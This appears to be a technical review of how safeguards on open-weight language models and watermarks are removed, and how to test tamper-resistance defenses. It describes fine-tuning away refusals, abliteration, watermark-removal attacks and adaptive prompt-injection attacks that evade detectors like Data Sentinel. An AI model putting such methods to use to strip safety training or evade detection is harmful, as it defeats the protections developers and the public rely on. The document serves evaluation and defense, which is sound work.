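The best-known impossibility result for watermarks is broader than the one for fine-tuning, because it doesn't depend on how the watermark works. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without seriously reducing the output's quality. A *weak* watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. Training against a list of distortions aims to produce a weak watermark.

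The theorem assumes that the attacker has two tools:

- **A quality oracle** scores how well an output answers the original prompt. It has to be reliable only up to the quality of the watermarked model's own outputs.
- **A perturbation oracle** makes small random changes. Each change must have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and repeated changes must be able to reach a broad sample of the good outputs in a feasible number of steps.

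An efficient attacker who can make random changes to a watermarked output and judge the quality of the results can almost always produce an unmarked output of equal or better quality. The attacker keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality below the original's. A detector that rarely gives false alarms can flag only a small share of all good outputs, so enough random changes will probably lead to an unmarked one. The attack works even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermark was used.

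Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks in Llama-2-7B. The detectors' average scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual detection threshold of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the original texts slightly higher, by less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this comparison included only successful attacks.

Both assumptions can be challenged. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a model that can write good answers can also score them. The perturbation oracle seems harder to guarantee, especially for long documents in which many details must agree. Small changes might rarely preserve quality or never lead far from the original. The theorem also allows the meaning to change. A student who needs any good essay fits the assumptions well, but someone spreading a fake picture of a particular event needs the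 result to show the same event. The quality score could include that requirement, but this would leave fewer acceptable outputs to move between.

Wherever its assumptions hold, the theorem applies no matter which attacks are simulated in training, and it also covers watermarks in what an image depicts, which Zhao and colleagues had suggested as an alternative. It does not cover ownership watermarks in a model's weights.

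### Raised costs and other routes

A weak watermark can still trace exact copies, help keep generated text out of training data, and make cheating or misinformation harder.

For models with open weights, Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the defense, from security against a determined attacker. Slowing training can help prevent people from removing refusals by accident, and it may deter attackers with little skill or money. Attacking a large model could be expensive. Their most expensive attack ended with about 14 times as many weights as the original small model. If that ratio held for a model with eight billion weights, the attacker would have to train a model with about 110 billion. But the defender would first have to stop the attacker from merging the added layers, and honest users would have to run a model more than twice its original size.

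The fine-tuning theorem also does not limit defenses that remove knowledge instead of slowing training. An attacker who can train quickly still needs data containing the knowledge the model lacks. Rosati and colleagues suggest exploring defenses that don't rely on training, such as functional encryption and hardware that verifies what it is running.

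## How to test a defense for dependence on its simulated attacker

Defenses like TAR come with no proof of how far their protection extends, so developers have to attack them to find out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a good evaluation can show that a defense is broken but cannot prove that it is secure. A new attack may also succeed because it is stronger against every model or because the defense never worked, so a test for dependence on the simulated attacker has to rule out these explanations.

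### List what the simulated attacks have in common

The tester starts by writing down every property of the simulated attacker, including settings that the developer never thought of as choices. For TAR's biosecurity version, the list might look like this:

| Property | TAR's simulated attacks | Possible deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Fine-tuning | Abliteration, pruning |
| Objective | Predict the next token | Preference loss, reinforcement learning |
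| Data | Three mixtures of text | New sources, harmless text only |
| Order of data | Hazardous throughout, or harmless first | Hazardous first |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Others |
| Learning rate | Two values | Higher and lower values |
| Schedule | Full rate from the first step | Warmup, gradual decline |
| Batch size | 64 examples | Smaller and larger |
| Length | 64 steps | Hundreds or thousands of steps |
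| Tries | One per update | Many, keeping the best |

Some properties appear only in the code, like the data orders that TAR's tests reused from training.

The tester should also run the simulated attack on an undefended model. If it does little damage there, the defense was trained against a weak attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many image defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to training attacks that did not reliably find adversarial examples. The same check applies to test attacks, since several in the unlearning experiments turned out to be too weak to count.

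### Change one property, then several

Changing one property at a time shows which one the defense depends on. With two alternatives for each of the eleven properties in the table, this takes 22 tests and a baseline, while testing every combination would take 177,147. But a defense might withstand LoRA and a higher learning rate separately and fail against both together, so the tester also needs an automated search over combinations, like the 40 tries per attack in *TamperBench*. If 5% of combinations break the defense, 40 random picks will still miss all of them 13% of the time.

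Each changed attack needs a matching run on an undefended model. Let *h* be the attack success rate, with subscripts for the defended model and the undefended one (0). The part of the increase that is specific to the defense is

$$D=\big[h_{\text{def}}(\text{new})-h_{\text{def}}(\text{sim})\big]-\big[h_{0}(\text{new})-h_{0}(\text{sim})\big],$$

where the new attack and the simulated one have the same budget.

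PATCHER's results show why the subtraction matters. Its standard test attack closely resembled the simulated one, and a model given only plain refusal training can serve as the undefended model. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased the attack's success by 43.5 points against PATCHER and 28.8 points against plain refusal training, so *D* is 14.7. Switching the optimizer to RMSProp increased success by 24.0 points against PATCHER and 4.6 points against plain refusal training, so *D* is 19.4. The change of optimizer is therefore better evidence that PATCHER depends on its simulated attacker, even though the higher learning rate is the more dangerous attack.

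*D* is unreliable when a success rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the rate then has little room to fall or rise. It also can't separate the effect of simulation from the rest of the defense's training. To isolate that effect, the developer has to retrain the defense with different simulated attacks, as TAR's developers did by changing the order of the data.

### Hold back whole families of attack

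When a developer repairs a defense after it fails a test, that test becomes part of the training process. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to the test data held out when training an ordinary model. It also says that if the developer changes the defense after an evaluation, the next adaptive attack must account for the new version.

It is better to hold back a whole family of attacks, such as all those that edit the weights without fine-tuning. Holding back one learning rate is not enough, because the developer will have tuned the defense against similar ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates that can weaken a model's safety but have rarely been used against tamper-resistant models. They include pruning, merging, quantization (storing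 the weights less precisely) and distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers).

If a held-out attack family breaks the defense and the developer changes the training in response, the next test needs a different family, preferably one that somebody else chooses. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses whose main evidence was a near-zero attack success rate on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

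### Find out why the defense works, then attack that

An adaptive attack starts from an explanation of how the defense works. For example, Qi and colleagues guessed that TAR relied on unstable first steps, so they chose a gentler schedule for their attack.

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Almost no developers of image defenses tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined, at least partly. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to their own.

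For each defense, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, wrote down why the defense might fail, and built the simplest attack that would test that guess. If the attack failed, they used what they had learned to try again. They put much of their effort into the attacker's loss, which has to be easy to optimize and has to improve only when the attack gets stronger. In RepNoise's original tests, the attacker's loss could improve without the attack getting stronger, because it also rewarded predicting the questions and the padding.

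No single strategy worked against all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. An automated search like *TamperBench*'s is therefore a useful minimum, but it can't replace a person who studies the defense.

Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise on twelve language-model defenses. These defenses protect against jailbreaks or against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model reads. The attackers changed only the model's input, so the success rates don't carry over to attacks on weights, but three of the results bear on simulated attackers:

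- **Training on a fixed set of attacks.** MetaSecAlign's training included attack examples prepared in advance. A standard set of injections succeeded against it 2% of the time, and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.
- **Training against an optimizing attacker.** Data Sentinel is a detector trained against an opponent that tries to evade it, and its developers reported that it missed almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case with prompts that redefined the task, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task about as well as an undefended model.
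- **Knowing the defense.** A search that knew nothing about a defense called MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of how MELON works, it succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues argue that adversarial training can give meaningful robustness, but only if it optimizes the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack it used. Data Sentinel's failure is consistent with the second limit.

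People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a public contest collectively succeeded every time.

### Enough runs, and more than an average

Two examples with invented numbers show how an honest test can still mislead.

Suppose an attack breaks a defense in 20% of runs, depending on the random seed. A tester who runs it five times has a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of seeing it fail every time, and may then report that the defense holds. The tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Five failures are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 45%. The attacker needs five tries on average to succeed and can discard the failures.

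Suppose a tester runs 26 attacks on an unlearned model. The model answers 28% of the dangerous questions correctly after each of 24 attacks, and 68% after each of the other two. The average is 31%, only six points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked and get 68%.

A report should therefore give the worst result first, with the number of runs behind it. *TamperBench* also reports the average, which is useful because it gives some idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do. Near-duplicate attacks, like many of those in TAR's first tests, should not each count in full in that average.

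### When the test is unfair to the defense

A tester who tries hard enough can also make a useful defense look worthless. The more results an attacker chooses from, the more the best one depends on luck. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends scoring each picture by whichever attack worked best on it. This is right for image classifiers, because the attacker can choose a different attack for each picture. The equivalent for language models is the best-of-96 scoring used in the abliteration tests. An attacker can easily see which copies refused, but a novice may not be able to tell which of the remaining answers is correct. The tester should therefore also score the best single copy, as Kuo and colleagues did, and give the unattacked model the same number of tries.

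Searches also tend to select models with ruined capabilities, and a limit on lost capability, like *TamperBench*'s 10%, is hard to enforce with a small test. *TamperBench* used 560 questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, the limit allows a drop of 4.5 percentage points, but the sampling error is about two points. Some of the selected models may therefore have exceeded the limit, and retesting them on new questions would identify most of those that did. Harmfulness scores also need checking because automated judges are themselves models that an attack can fool, so Nasr and colleagues verified every successful attack by hand.

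Finally, a test may use an attack that real attackers would not choose because they would have better options. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss before release, and estimates that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many tries, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not. Similarly, an attack that takes more computation than training an equivalent model from scratch is weak evidence about a defense, because nobody would have reason to use it.

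### Cost-to-break curves

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The practical question is then how much a defense raises the attacker's costs, which a single pass or fail can't answer. A *cost-to-break curve* can. For each cost *c*, it shows the most harmful model that an attacker could get without losing too much capability:

$$H_\theta(c)=\max_{a}\;h(a(\theta))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{cost}(a)\le c,\;\;\text{capability}(a(\theta))\ge\kappa.$$

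The curve never falls as the attacker's budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use less of it. The defense breaks at the budget where the curve crosses a level of harm chosen in advance. Dividing that budget by the same figure for an undefended model shows how much the defense helped. The minimum capability κ should be the same for both models. Otherwise, a defense that ruins the model before release makes the attacker's task look easier than it is.

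Rosati and colleagues counted the steps needed to reach 60% on biosecurity questions, which allows a rough version of this calculation. An attacker who chose the best of the four learning rates they tested would need 10 steps for the undefended model, 30 for RepNoise, 43 for NPO with SAM and 66 for TAR. TAR made the attack 6.6 times as long.

To draw the curve, the tester should run a separate attack for each budget. Zloczower and colleagues warn that the early points on their own curves fall within the warmup of a schedule meant for the full run. Those points overstate how many steps a short attack needs, because an attacker who planned to stop early would use a shorter schedule. The curve should also extend well past the length of the simulated attack. Zloczower and colleagues recall a check that researchers proposed for image classifiers in 2019, which is to double the number of attack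 steps and confirm that the attack doesn't become more successful. If the attack does become more successful, the original test was too short.

The unit used to measure an attack's resources also matters. Casper and colleagues note that different researchers count tokens, steps, computation or effort. Steps are convenient but hard to compare, since one step may use four examples or 64. Computation and the number of distinct harmful examples are better measures. The total should include failed runs and the search for good settings. The tester should also report the resources needed to repeat the attack with known settings, because the first attacker may publish them.

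Nasr and colleagues would object to measuring how hard a defense is to break. They give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, and they don't regard one as truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can defeat it in a day. For open weights, that standard would rule out every known defense, including those that might stop a casual attacker. But the objection is a good reason to express the curve in dollars. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At those prices, making an attack 6.6 times as long would deter very few people who wanted to do serious harm, unless suitable training data were hard to get.

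### How developers and governments test releases

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most detailed public example of a developer attacking its own open-weight model before release. Wallace and colleagues assumed in advance an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and who could collect specialized data but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning, once to stop it refusing and again to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

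It was easy to cut the refusal rate to nearly zero while keeping the model's general abilities. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the maximized model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the rest. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Training the model for hacking made little difference, and it still scored below o3.

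Wallace and colleagues kept their training and test challenges separate, much as a tester of defenses should. They trained on 264 hacking challenges, used a second set to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level challenges for the final evaluation. Their comparison with other open-weight models was less even because they did not fine-tune those models for harm, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the alternatives already were.

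The study assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured what capabilities an attacker would then have, rather than testing a tamper-resistant defense. This approach is safer for a release decision because the conclusion doesn't depend on whether a defense generalizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways in which a malicious party could modify the model. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold. If a future model crosses such a threshold, this approach will no longer justify a release, and the developer will need evidence that a defense holds.

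Few developers publish tests like these. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They say the field still has no standard procedure, and they worry that without one, developers could pass weak tests with superficial safeguards.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar process for Inkling, an open-weight model that the company does not place at the frontier. The process combined internal evaluations, early access for four outside organizations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, under such comparisons, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any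 one standing out, because each is only slightly more capable than the last.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes jointly evaluated a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. A capability score helps show how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, but it does not measure how hard those safeguards are to remove.

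### What a claim should say

A claim about a defended model should specify the attacker's skill, the families of attack and the attack budget, much as the TL-15 rating does for safes. Qi and colleagues also want developers to say which modifications they designed the defense for and which they tested. A modest claim, such as that the defense prevents people from removing refusals by accident, can still be valuable if nobody presents the defense as protection against a determined attacker.

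The comparison with safes is imperfect because one attacker can publish the modified model for everyone else. The claim should therefore assume an attacker as skilled as the most capable person likely to publish a modified version, not the average user.

Anyone who claims a defense works should also say who tested it. Papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other teams test them.

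The claim "Our model resists tampering" meets none of these requirements. This invented claim meets them: "An outside team that knew how the defense works attacked the model with full fine-tuning, LoRA and abliteration, using up to 5,000 steps, 10,000 harmful examples and 50 tries for each method. An attack succeeded if the resulting model fulfilled more than 15% of harmful requests and kept at least 90% of the undefended model's general-knowledge score. Full fine-tuning and abliteration never succeeded. LoRA succeeded after 900 steps, compared with 100 on the undefended model. Nobody tested reinforcement learning or merging."
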